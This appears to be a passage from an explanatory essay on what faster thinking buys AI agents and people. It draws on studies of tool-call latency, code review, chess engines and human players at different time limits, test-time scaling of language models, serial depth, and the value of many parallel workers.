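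An agent can also start a tool before it has finished reasoning. Bai and colleagues built a system in which a branch of the model's own reasoning process predicts, shortly after reasoning begins, which tool the model will use and with what input. If the model assigns the prediction a high enough probability, the system runs the tool while the reasoning continues. The result is then ready when the model needs it, unless the prediction was wrong, in which case the agent waits as usual. On GAIA, this cut the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The slowest questions gained more, with the time within which 95% of questions finished falling from 132 to 108 seconds.

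Guessing a tool call early is difficult because the tool's input often depends on the reasoning. At the start, the model predicted the right tool for 98% of the GAIA questions but the exact input for only 8%. At the end of its reasoning, it predicted the input correctly 97.5% of the time, but by then it had no reasoning left to do while the tool ran.

Even perfect guesses would have a limited effect. On BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, tools took 37% of the time, so running them entirely while the model thinks would make the agent 1.58 times as fast. This would not raise the cap that Amdahl's law sets for instant thinking, because a model that thinks faster leaves less time for tools to run while it thinks, and one that thinks instantly leaves none. Running several tools at once would help, but Bai and colleagues report that only 15–25% of the tool calls in GAIA and in a programming benchmark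 could run at the same time as the call before them.

### From code to finished software

When an organisation uses agents to make software, someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release the result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

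Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. The increase shrank at each later stage. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (requests for colleagues to check changes and merge them into the main code). They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

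Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review. At any value below 1, even unlimited code produces only a finite gain, much as in Amdahl's law.

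But Amdahl's law alone would not produce these numbers. If every release needed the same number of commits, developers who wrote code faster would move the hours they saved to testing and review, and commits and releases would rise together. Commits rose much more than releases, so either a lot of the new code was never released or each release now contains more changes. In the second case, counting releases understates the gain. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, so there is little sign of a large gain that release counts miss. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet.

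### Time to solution and output per year

Amdahl's law limits the time to solution for one task, but it does not limit output in the same way. As in the earlier laboratory example, output can still rise in proportion to speed if the system works on other tasks while it waits and all the waits can run at the same time.

Code review is different because each change uses up some of a reviewer's time. Suppose a developer writes one change an hour, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check it. If the developer becomes fifty times faster, the first change is ready for release after about 31 minutes instead of 90. By the end of an eight-hour day, the developer has written 400 changes and the reviewer has checked about 16. Output has doubled, which is the most the reviewer can handle. The last change of the day has to wait 24 working days for review, so its time to solution is much longer than the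 original 90 minutes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a mid-sized software firm dealt with this. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

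Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising with continued use, approaching twice the original level after ten months. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt the tools. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so the increase did not come mainly from longer hours or from splitting work into smaller pieces.

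Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The firm avoided the backlog in the example partly by changing how it reviewed code. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automation and lighter checking therefore shortened review, which would otherwise have limited the gains from writing code faster with AI tools.

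AI has lengthened code review in some cases and removed it in others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and they closed faster than those written by people alone or AI alone.

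Skipping review saves time only if it does not create more work later. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the rates at which developers reversed or later fixed merged changes stayed flat. This is some evidence that lighter review did little harm, though the rates include only faults noticed by April 2026.

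## What more thinking time buys

Even when a problem involves no waiting, the argument for proportional gains still assumes that results grow in proportion to thinking time. The best test of this assumption keeps the thinker the same and changes only the time allowed. Most of the evidence comes from chess, because a program can play thousands of games against a slower copy of itself and people play serious chess at very different speeds.

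### Chess engines against slower copies of themselves

The Elo system expresses a chess player's strength as a number. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a world champion at about 2800. The difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the player's expected score is

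E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In the example that *Rapid rating*, a chess glossary entry, works through, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

An engine tester's report from 2021, *time odds matches*, covers 35,750 games in which engines played copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The two copies had an average of one and two seconds per move in the shortest games, and eight and sixteen in the longest. The table gives the rating points that five of the eleven engines gained from each doubling. The last two columns extrapolate each engine's average gain per doubling to a fifty-fold time advantage.

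| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Points for 50 times the speed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 158 | 71% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 217 | 78% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 419 | 92% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 545 | 96% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 665 | 98% |

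A fifty-fold speed advantage is 5.64 doublings. Stockfish 11 gained 297 points over four doublings, or about 74 each. At that rate, 5.64 doublings would add 419 points, and the fast copy would score 92% against the slow one. This probably overstates the gain, because each doubling was already adding less by the fourth. Even 419 points is less than the gap between a good club player and a master.

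The way engines work should produce roughly equal gains per doubling. An engine looks ahead one move at a time, and each new level multiplies the number of positions. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who co-created the chess machine Belle, had it play against versions of itself that looked one level further ahead. By the estimates of the time, an extra level was worth about 250 points and required about 5.5 times as much work, or roughly 100 points per doubling. With fifty times the speed, such a machine could look only 2.3 levels further ahead, much as the fast mind gained only one digit on the cipher.

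Thompson also found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. A test of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, shows the same decline over a much wider range. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move raised its rating by 303 points, while doubling from about two million to four million raised it by 79. A fiftyfold increase in speed would add about 1,300 points at the slow end of this range and about 660 at the fast end.

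Part of the decline for the best engines comes from draws. With two seconds against one, the faster copy of Stockfish 14 won about 13% of its games, lost 3% and drew the rest. The faster copy of Fruit won 48% and lost 13%. Fruit's rating gain was three times as large, but the faster Stockfish won 84% of the games that weren't drawn, compared with 78% for the faster Fruit. Doubling the time still gave Stockfish a clear advantage over its slower copy, but the high draw rate kept most of that advantage from showing in the rating.

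Stockfish's developers deal with this by starting many test games from positions that favour one side. *Useful data*, a page from the project's documentation, reports that at the same speed, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points from such positions and by 72 from more balanced ones. But the gain from a fifth more time has shrunk in the unbalanced games too, from 38 points with Stockfish 7 to 25 with Stockfish 15.

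The same page shows how much extra speed a weaker program needs to match a better one. Stockfish 14 needs roughly six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in games of about ten seconds a side, and roughly sixteen times as long in games of about a minute a side. Speed can therefore make up for lower quality, but slower games require a larger speedup.

### People with less time on the clock

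People also play worse with less time, and each halving lowers their playing strength about as much as it lowers a middling engine's. Regan rates players by comparing their moves with those that strong engines choose, so he can measure a drop in quality even when both players are short of time. At standard speed, a player has 150 minutes for the first sixty moves, compared with 25 minutes in a common form of rapid chess and five in blitz. Regan found that play was 240 points weaker in rapid games than in standard ones and 575 points weaker in blitz, with a margin of about 25 points on each figure.

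Cutting the time from 150 minutes to 25, a factor of six, lowered playing strength by about 93 points per halving. Cutting it from 25 minutes to five lowered it by another 335 points, or about 144 per halving. As with engines, extra time helped players more when they had little of it. If players kept gaining 93 points per doubling beyond standard speed, a person who thought fifty times faster would gain about 520 points and score 95% against a copy of themselves thinking at normal speed. The true figure is probably smaller, since the gain per doubling was already shrinking as players got more time.

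The figure of 240 is less certain than its margin suggests. Regan's earlier analysis, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), gave a preliminary estimate of a 280–290 point drop for the World Rapid Championships, which use the same time limit. For the Melody Amber tournaments, which allowed ten minutes more, the drop was 200–210 points.

Psychologists have reached very different conclusions from the same tournaments. Fernand Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* discusses a 2003 study in which Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' rapid games in Monaco with slower games between the same players. The players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and less than thirty seconds in the rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst counted a move as a blunder if a chess engine scored it at least one and a half pawns below the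 best move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones.

Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial loss. Gobet replied that cutting thinking time to less than a sixth had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, and the share of moves that were blunders by only 0.18 percentage points. He argued that the play of someone who relied mainly on calculating ahead would have worsened much more, so grandmasters must rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns, which takes little time.

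By Regan's measure, however, the players in these tournaments were about 200 points weaker than at standard speed, so they would have scored only 24% against themselves at that speed. The two results are compatible because, as Gobet himself notes, top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders, and a count of blunders leaves out the small errors. The benefit of thinking time therefore depends a great deal on whether one counts blunders or games won.

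*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in blitz games, where players had less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. This is good evidence that fast recognition explains much of the difference between strong and weak players. It does not show that extra thinking time adds little to a player's performance, because the players' ranking would stay the same even if everyone played 575 points worse in blitz.

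*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) examines games from an online chess server and world championship matches. The researchers found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got tighter. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

Comparing the moves people make quickly with those they make slowly is an unreliable way to measure the value of thinking longer. Regan made this comparison for chess players rated 2000–2200 at a 2024 team championship for seniors. The moves they made within ten seconds matched a rating of 3235, far above the world champion's, while those that took five to ten minutes matched a rating of 1460. Eight-year-olds' quickest moves were also their best.

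The players moved quickly when the right move was obvious and slowly when the position was difficult, so the difficulty, rather than the extra thought, explains why their slow moves were worse. When they had to hurry, with three minutes or less remaining, the quality of their moves fell to about 1540. Long reasoning by a language model can also be mistaken for the cause of a wrong answer, because it often indicates a hard question. Testing whether longer reasoning helps requires changing the reasoning limit on the same questions.

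### Language models with more time

Language models often show a pattern like that of chess engines. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest against test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time OpenAI multiplied the compute by the same factor. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents generally got further in simulated cyberattacks when they had a larger token budget.

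A token limit restricts how much a model can think, however fast it runs. If a model does better with ten times as many tokens, running it ten times faster could produce the better result in the original time. But accuracy cannot keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, because it cannot exceed 100%, and it may level off much earlier.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared people with AI agents at several time limits in RE-Bench (2024), which consists of seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made progress quickly and then gained little from more time, while the people kept improving. A faster chip would therefore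 do little for an agent that has stopped improving after two hours, but a person who is still improving after eight would benefit much more from thinking faster.

The agents in RE-Bench used models from 2024, and current agents can do useful work for much longer. But Wiedmann and colleagues varied the time limit in their astronomy and genomics tasks and found that newer agents can also use their time poorly. On three of the four tasks, they measured how far the agent closed the gap between the language model's own score and the score of a specialist model built for the task.

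With the largest of the three Qwen models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, a longer time limit raised both the share of runs that finished and the average score. With the two smaller models, more runs finished but the average score fell. This may be partly because the extra time let weak runs finish that would otherwise have had no score, but the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every limit, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that an agent that does not know how to proceed may use the extra time to continue with an unproductive approach.

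Instructions affected the agents' scores much more than the time limit did. Instructions for a task, which ranged from the name of the right specialist model to a full recipe, changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical variation between repeated runs. The time limit changed it by only 0.14 to 0.26 times that variation. In repeat tests with Claude Sonnet 5, however, time mattered more than instructions. The time limits also included the time that tools took to run, so these results are only a rough guide to the value of thinking time alone.

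In the fourth task, the agents would often have done better to answer immediately. The task was a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, which the language model could answer by itself with about 97% accuracy. The specialist model available to the agents reached only 67%, but nearly every agent used it anyway, and the average accuracy was about 69%. More time does not correct a mistake like this unless the agent uses the extra time to question its plan.

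Agents used their time better when they could check their work. Wiedmann and colleagues gave two models a tool that scored a draft answer against the correct solution. This raised the average score on every task, though the runs took longer. Telling an agent to verify its answer had little effect. In most real problems, nobody has the correct solution to check against, but a mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can run tests. Extra thinking should help more in fields where it is possible to tell a good answer from a bad one.

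### Time saved and problems gained

If a problem requires only thinking, a mind fifty times faster solves it in a fiftieth of the time, even where curves like these imply that it solves few additional problems within a fixed time limit. Let F(t) be the share of a set of such problems that a thinker can solve within t hours at ordinary speed. A copy that is s times faster solves the share F(st) within the same t hours, and a problem that took T hours now takes T/s hours. This speedup doesn't depend on the shape of F, which determines only how many new problems the faster copy can solve within the limit.

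Suppose a thinker solves 40% of a set of problems within an hour, and each doubling of thinking time adds five percentage points. Thinking 50 times faster (s = 50) gives 5.64 doublings, which add 28 points, so the faster thinker solves 68% within an hour, or 1.7 times as many. A problem that used to take the full hour now takes 72 seconds. The time needed for a given problem therefore falls in exact proportion to speed, but the number of problems solved within an hour grows slowly.

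The slow growth in this example comes from how solving times are distributed across the problems. If every doubling of thinking time adds the same number of solved problems, then as many problems take between one and two hours as take between 32 and 64. If every problem in another set took the original thinker about thirty hours, that thinker would solve none within an hour, while the faster one would solve each in about 36 minutes. A curve measured on one test is therefore a poor guide to another field, even for the same thinker.

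A thinker may be unable to solve some problems at any speed. Suppose a thinker works on a hundred problems and can try one new approach to each of them per hour. On sixty of the problems, every approach has a 10% chance of success. The other forty require an idea that this thinker will never have. After an hour, it will have solved about six problems. A copy fifty times faster would solve nearly all of the sixty in that time, or about ten times as many. Making it fifty times faster again would add less than one more problem, because almost all the problems left would be the forty it can't solve.

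It is hard to tell in advance which problems a thinker can't solve and which only need more time. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set. The model could spend up to $300 or 72 hours on each problem, and it solved two. If it ran fifty times faster, it could do 150 days' worth of its current thinking in 72 hours. That might be enough to solve many of the other 66 problems, or none of them.

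The type of limit also matters. If the model stops when its 72 hours run out, faster generation lets it think more about the problem. If it stops when it has spent $300, faster generation only makes it stop sooner, and it might even think less, since providers charge more per token for their fast services.

Some evidence suggests that a large increase in thinking time may not make up for a difference in skill. Gobet recounts that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared the world champion Max Euwe with a strong amateur. Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than the amateur did after fifteen minutes, so an amateur who thought 180 times faster would still have understood it less well in the same five seconds. De Groot attributed Euwe's advantage to years of practice and study, which let him see the promising moves almost at once. A fast amateur could in principle acquire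 some of this knowledge by studying quickly, but not by thinking longer about that one position.

### Contests

Even when results improve slowly with thinking time, extra time can decide a contest, because one side only has to do better than the other. In the engine test, Stockfish 14 gained only 24 rating points when it had sixteen seconds per move instead of eight, and 89% of the games were draws. But the copy with more time won about four-fifths of the remaining games. If the two copies replayed every draw until one of them won, the copy with twice as much time would usually win. The four-fifths figure is a rough estimate because so few games had a winner.

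Small differences also matter near the top of a ranking. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov was only slightly weaker, by about 100 rating points, when he played about six strong opponents at once and had far less time per move. Van Harreveld and colleagues object that losing 100 points would have dropped a player from first in the world to about tenth.

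Speed can matter even more in a race to solve a problem first. Suppose two rivals would each reach the solution by the same steps in 100 hours. If one thinks 2% faster, it finishes about two hours earlier and takes the whole prize. Luck makes such a small advantage less valuable. If both rivals have the same constant chance of finding the solution in each hour of thinking, and one thinks s times as fast as the other, the faster one wins with probability s / (s + 1). This is 52% for a rival that thinks 10% faster and 98% for one that thinks fifty times as fast.

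In many contests, the situation keeps changing while a player thinks. One experimenter tested how much this matters by slowing down a language model playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was already old at the time. Software described the game to it in text, and it replied with a list of actions.

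In earlier tests by other researchers, the game paused while the model was thinking, and the model won 11 of 20 games against the fifth level of the game's built-in opponent. When the experimenter let the game keep running while the model was thinking, the model lost every game at that level. The experimenter therefore switched to the weakest opponent and added delays to the model's responses, which already took about six seconds on average. The model's weights stayed the same, so only its speed changed.

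| Response time compared with normal | Games won out of ten |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10 |
| 2 times as long | 10 |
| 3 times | 9 |
| 4 times | 7 |
| 5 times | 2 |
| 6 times | 0 |

The model played only ten games at each speed, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from ten wins to none is too large to be chance. Doubling the response time made no visible difference, but at five times the normal delay the model lost most of its games. At that delay, it took too long to replace lost buildings and train new units after an attack. A constant change in rating per doubling would poorly describe a contest like this, in which a player has to respond before the damage becomes irreversible.

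A critic of the experiment objected that nobody had trained the model to play with a delay. A player trained with a delay would probably rely on defences that work without orders and concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy, whereas GPT-3.5 played as if it could respond quickly. The results may therefore exaggerate how much weaker a slow agent has to be. The critic suggested training new agents on a much simpler game at many different speeds, so that each would learn to play well at its own speed.

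The experimenter replied that a model with stronger reasoning might detect that it was too slow and change its strategy without training. The experiment could not test this because GPT-3.5 lacked that ability.

The same objection applies to agents that become faster. The critic pointed out that a fast StarCraft player would control individual units in much more detail than a slow one could. An agent that learned to play only at ordinary speed might not do this, so a test that simply sped it up could underestimate what a fast agent could achieve.

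## One fast thinker compared with many thinkers

An operator who cannot make a model think faster can usually run more copies of it. Fifty copies at ordinary speed have the same throughput as one copy at s = 50, and they often cost less because one chip can serve many of them at once. A fast thinker can do the work of fifty slower ones by doing their tasks in turn, but the fifty can match the fast thinker only if the work splits into parts that don't depend on each other.

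Suppose a project takes one person 100 hours of thinking. The first 20 hours are a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and any number of people can share the other 80. A person at s = 50 finishes in two hours. Fifty people at ordinary speed finish the shared work in 1.6 hours, but the chain still takes 20, so they need 21.6 hours in total, about 4.6 times as fast as one of them alone. A million people would still need 20 hours. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the chain taking the place of the external wait.

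### Serial depth

The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many workers there are. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that time, as an economic resource, is "the ability for events to happen one after another". For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also points out that the chipmaker Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, and infers that Intel expects its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

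The human brain can perform very few steps in sequence each second. According to the hundred-step rule, which Feldman and Ballard proposed in 1982, neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred sequential steps. Recognising a face in half a second takes at most about fifty, though billions of neurons may take part.

Computers can complete far more steps in sequence than people can. Yudkowsky imagines a human conversation that has lasted 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds. It would contain about a trillion remarks in sequence. A processor from 2013 could complete that many operations in sequence in about 15 minutes. An operation is much simpler than a remark, so the comparison is only about the number of steps in sequence.

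When several people work on the same problem without dividing it, they finish when the first of them does. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace notes that ten ordinary people searching the internet for a fact therefore gain more if their individual times vary more. If each of them needs between 5 and 15 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely, one person takes 10 minutes on average and the first of ten takes about 5.9. One person at ten times normal speed takes one minute on average. But if finding the fact is pure luck, with the same chance of success in every minute, the first of ten succeeds ten times sooner on average than one person alone, so ten people are as fast as one person at ten times normal speed.

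Grace thinks that a fast enough individual can do nearly anything a group can, and do it at least as well, because the individual doesn't have to communicate with anyone else. She considers a possible exception, that group members often have different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast system could try different approaches at different times.

### Problems that resist division

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate serial depth. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks directly from the printed numbers, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on each other, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the stack.

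The formal definition uses circuits built from layers of simple logic gates. The gates within a layer work at the same time, and the layers run one after another. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with the number of gates per layer growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and the number of layers no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. For example, predicting where a set of colliding billiard balls will end up is inherently serial, because an accurate general method has to follow the collisions step by step. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial too.

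The definition is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It relies on the assumption that some problems with reasonably fast solutions cannot be parallelised, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows, so it does not strictly apply to a Sudoku grid of fixed size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or come close enough to be useful. For some very hard problems, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. For example, fifty people breaking a cipher by testing every key can divide the keys among them and finish fifty times sooner.

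In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task that works like a maze. A language model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. It has to identify the only destination that can be reached from the start. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

The simplest version has two separate lines, each L connections long, with the start and each destination at the ends of the lines. A solver that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always find the answer with L − 1 look-ups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer it does no better than a coin toss. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tested language models on this version, a majority vote among many attempts did not help until each attempt was long enough.

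Harder versions have junctions and dead ends. The researchers trained one small model to write down only the shortest route. It could not compute far enough ahead to identify the right turns, so it succeeded about as often as random turns would, or 1 in 3 × 4^(d−1) for a maze with d levels. At five levels this is 1 in 768, and a 90% chance of at least one correct route would take about 1,770 attempts. Each extra level multiplies the number of attempts by about four. Another small model, which had learned to search systematically and back out of dead ends, solved the mazes perfectly in one longer chain of reasoning.

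Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in three larger models with 32 billion weights. These models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their general approach. But the researchers chose the task because it requires many steps that must be done in order, and they warn that a different balance between the length of each chain and the number of attempts may work better on other tasks. Once each chain is long enough, making more attempts can be a better use of computation than lengthening the chains further.

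### Experiments at similar budgets

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than people do, because an experimenter can have the same model use the same number of tokens sequentially or in parallel. In sequential reasoning, the model writes one long chain, or reads its previous attempt and tries to improve it. In parallel reasoning, it makes several separate attempts, and a vote or a checker picks the answer. The published results conflict, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how long each attempt could be.

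Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on two years of an American mathematics contest and on a set of graduate-level science questions. Sequential attempts, in which each builds on the last, beat separate attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B, which solved 76.7% of the 2025 contest problems with six sequential attempts and 30% with six separate ones. But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model can fit it into three sequential attempts but not into any single separate attempt, no matter how many it makes. The result is therefore strong evidence against replacing one long attempt with several that are too short, but much weaker evidence about attempts that have enough tokens.

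*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar result for long tasks that a model carries out over many turns. It compared letting Gemma3 12B reason before each answer with taking a vote among many immediate answers that together used the same number of tokens. Voting improved the results slightly, but reasoning improved them much more.

Once a model has reasoned for a while, parallel attempts do better than extending a single chain of thought. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), experimenters prompted mid-sized models to keep thinking, and accuracy rose at first and then fell. Dividing the same amount of thinking among several separate chains and taking a majority vote gave consistently better results.

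*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares chains of reasoning that the same model wrote for the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest chain was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, and the longest was right less often. Differences in difficulty cannot explain this, because the chains answered the same question. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since an attempt that goes wrong early may take longer to finish. Either way, an operator can start several attempts at once and accept the first to finish, which saves time and may also raise accuracy.

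Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed up to 131,072 tokens for each attempt at a mathematics or programming problem. On 100 programming problems, five models made two attempts each and kept the program that passed more of the examples supplied with the problem. This raised the share of problems they solved by 6.2 percentage points over a single attempt. Two of the models also tried criticising and revising their first answer, which changed their average score by less than one point. For these two models, making two attempts used about one and a half times as much computation as revision, but revision added so little that this difference is unlikely to explain why a second attempt helped more.

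Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the right one. When the models in Yang and colleagues' study made three attempts at each of 500 programming problems, at least one program was correct for 457 of them. When the models had to choose which program to submit, they submitted a correct one for only 376 problems. They often failed because they didn't return a choice. Choosing programs by running them on the supplied examples gave a correct one for 453 problems. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the models' own choices and a majority vote did about equally well.

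Sequential reasoning fails in a different way, because the model often stops exploring. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* that a model that keeps revising its work often settles on one answer or a small set of answers, which they call an attractor. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, an average of 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. Some attractors contained only wrong answers to questions that the same model got right in another run, so starting over would have helped more on those questions than giving the run more time.

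Rance and colleagues got fewer stuck runs by switching between different models during a run. The sequential method then found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the questions than parallel attempts did with the same computation. The gain is small, but it suggests that sequential reasoning can reach answers that repeated separate attempts miss, if something stops it from settling too early.

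The returns to parallel attempts also fall quickly. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran four small models on seven sets of questions, with up to 128 attempts per question and three ways of choosing an answer. For each of the 84 combinations, they compared the number of attempts per question that gave the best overall score with the number each question needed. In 79 combinations, the average question needed fewer attempts than it got, and in 78 of these it needed less than half.

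A minority of questions caused most of the excess. On some questions the model was always right or always wrong, so one attempt was as good as a hundred. On others, more attempts made the result worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2%. If the model is right 60% of the time instead, a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. Questions like this raise the number of attempts that works best overall, and every other question then gets that number too. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate how many attempts each question needs, which cut both computing time and memory use by more than half with little change in accuracy.

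### The parallel exponent

Forecasters often summarise the value of extra workers in one number, the parallel exponent λ. N workers working in parallel do as much useful work as N^λ workers would if nothing were lost to duplication and coordination. At λ = 1, nothing is lost. At λ = 0.4, fifty workers do only as much as 50^0.4, or about 4.8, workers would without those losses, and doubling their number raises their output by about a third. Making one worker think faster causes no such losses if the work is all thinking.

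| λ | What 50 ordinary workers are worth | Ordinary workers needed to match one at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 15 | about 270 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | about 17,700 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | about 310 million |

The difference between having faster copies and having more copies matters even when throughput is the same. At λ = 0.4, 2,500 copies at ordinary speed are equivalent to about 23 workers. Fifty copies at fifty times the speed produce the same number of tokens per hour but are equivalent to about 240 workers.

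The exponent comes from economists' models of technological progress, in which doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor. The obvious way to estimate it is to compare the growth in the number of researchers with the growth in what they discover. Yudkowsky makes this comparison informally. He judges that science changed the world about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, although the second period had far more scientists, and concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. He admits he has only distant knowledge of most of the fields involved.

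A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* went further, using four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that total output hardly depended on the number of scientists. Taken literally, this estimate implies that λ is close to zero. Another commenter replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, citing research on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. The first graphene experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do and won a Nobel Prize, but a decade later a publishable experiment required stacking several layers of material almost perfectly.

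The same history is compatible with very different values of λ. Suppose the number of scientists grew a thousandfold while the rate of discovery stayed the same. If discoveries did not get harder, λ is zero. If they became 16 times as hard, λ is about 0.4, and if they became a thousand times as hard, λ is 1. Nobody has a good independent measure of how much harder discoveries have become, so a value such as 0.4 is largely a judgement.

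A 1999 chess game gives a more direct, though imperfect, comparison of one thinker with many. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team that chose its moves by majority vote. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars and a master guided the discussion. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, even though it lost. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forums during the game, while the team had no access to his thinking, and that this substantially weakens the evidence. The game also didn't compare equally skilled thinkers, since most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov.

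Some large tasks are very easy to divide among many workers. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, described a port of 535,496 lines of code that took 11 days and used about 50 agent workflows. Porting software means rewriting it for a different language or system while keeping its behaviour the same, so most of the design decisions have already been made. Anyone who rewrites one part can compare it with the original without waiting for the other parts.

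The port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 970 per workflow. If all fifty workflows ran throughout and lost nothing to coordination, one workflow alone would have needed about 550 days. At λ = 0.4, one workflow would have needed about 53. The port is good evidence that many agents can finish a very large job quickly, but estimating λ from it would require knowing how long one workflow takes on its own. Inventing Bun would have been much harder to divide, because early design decisions determine which later ones have to be made.

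### A ceiling on useful workers

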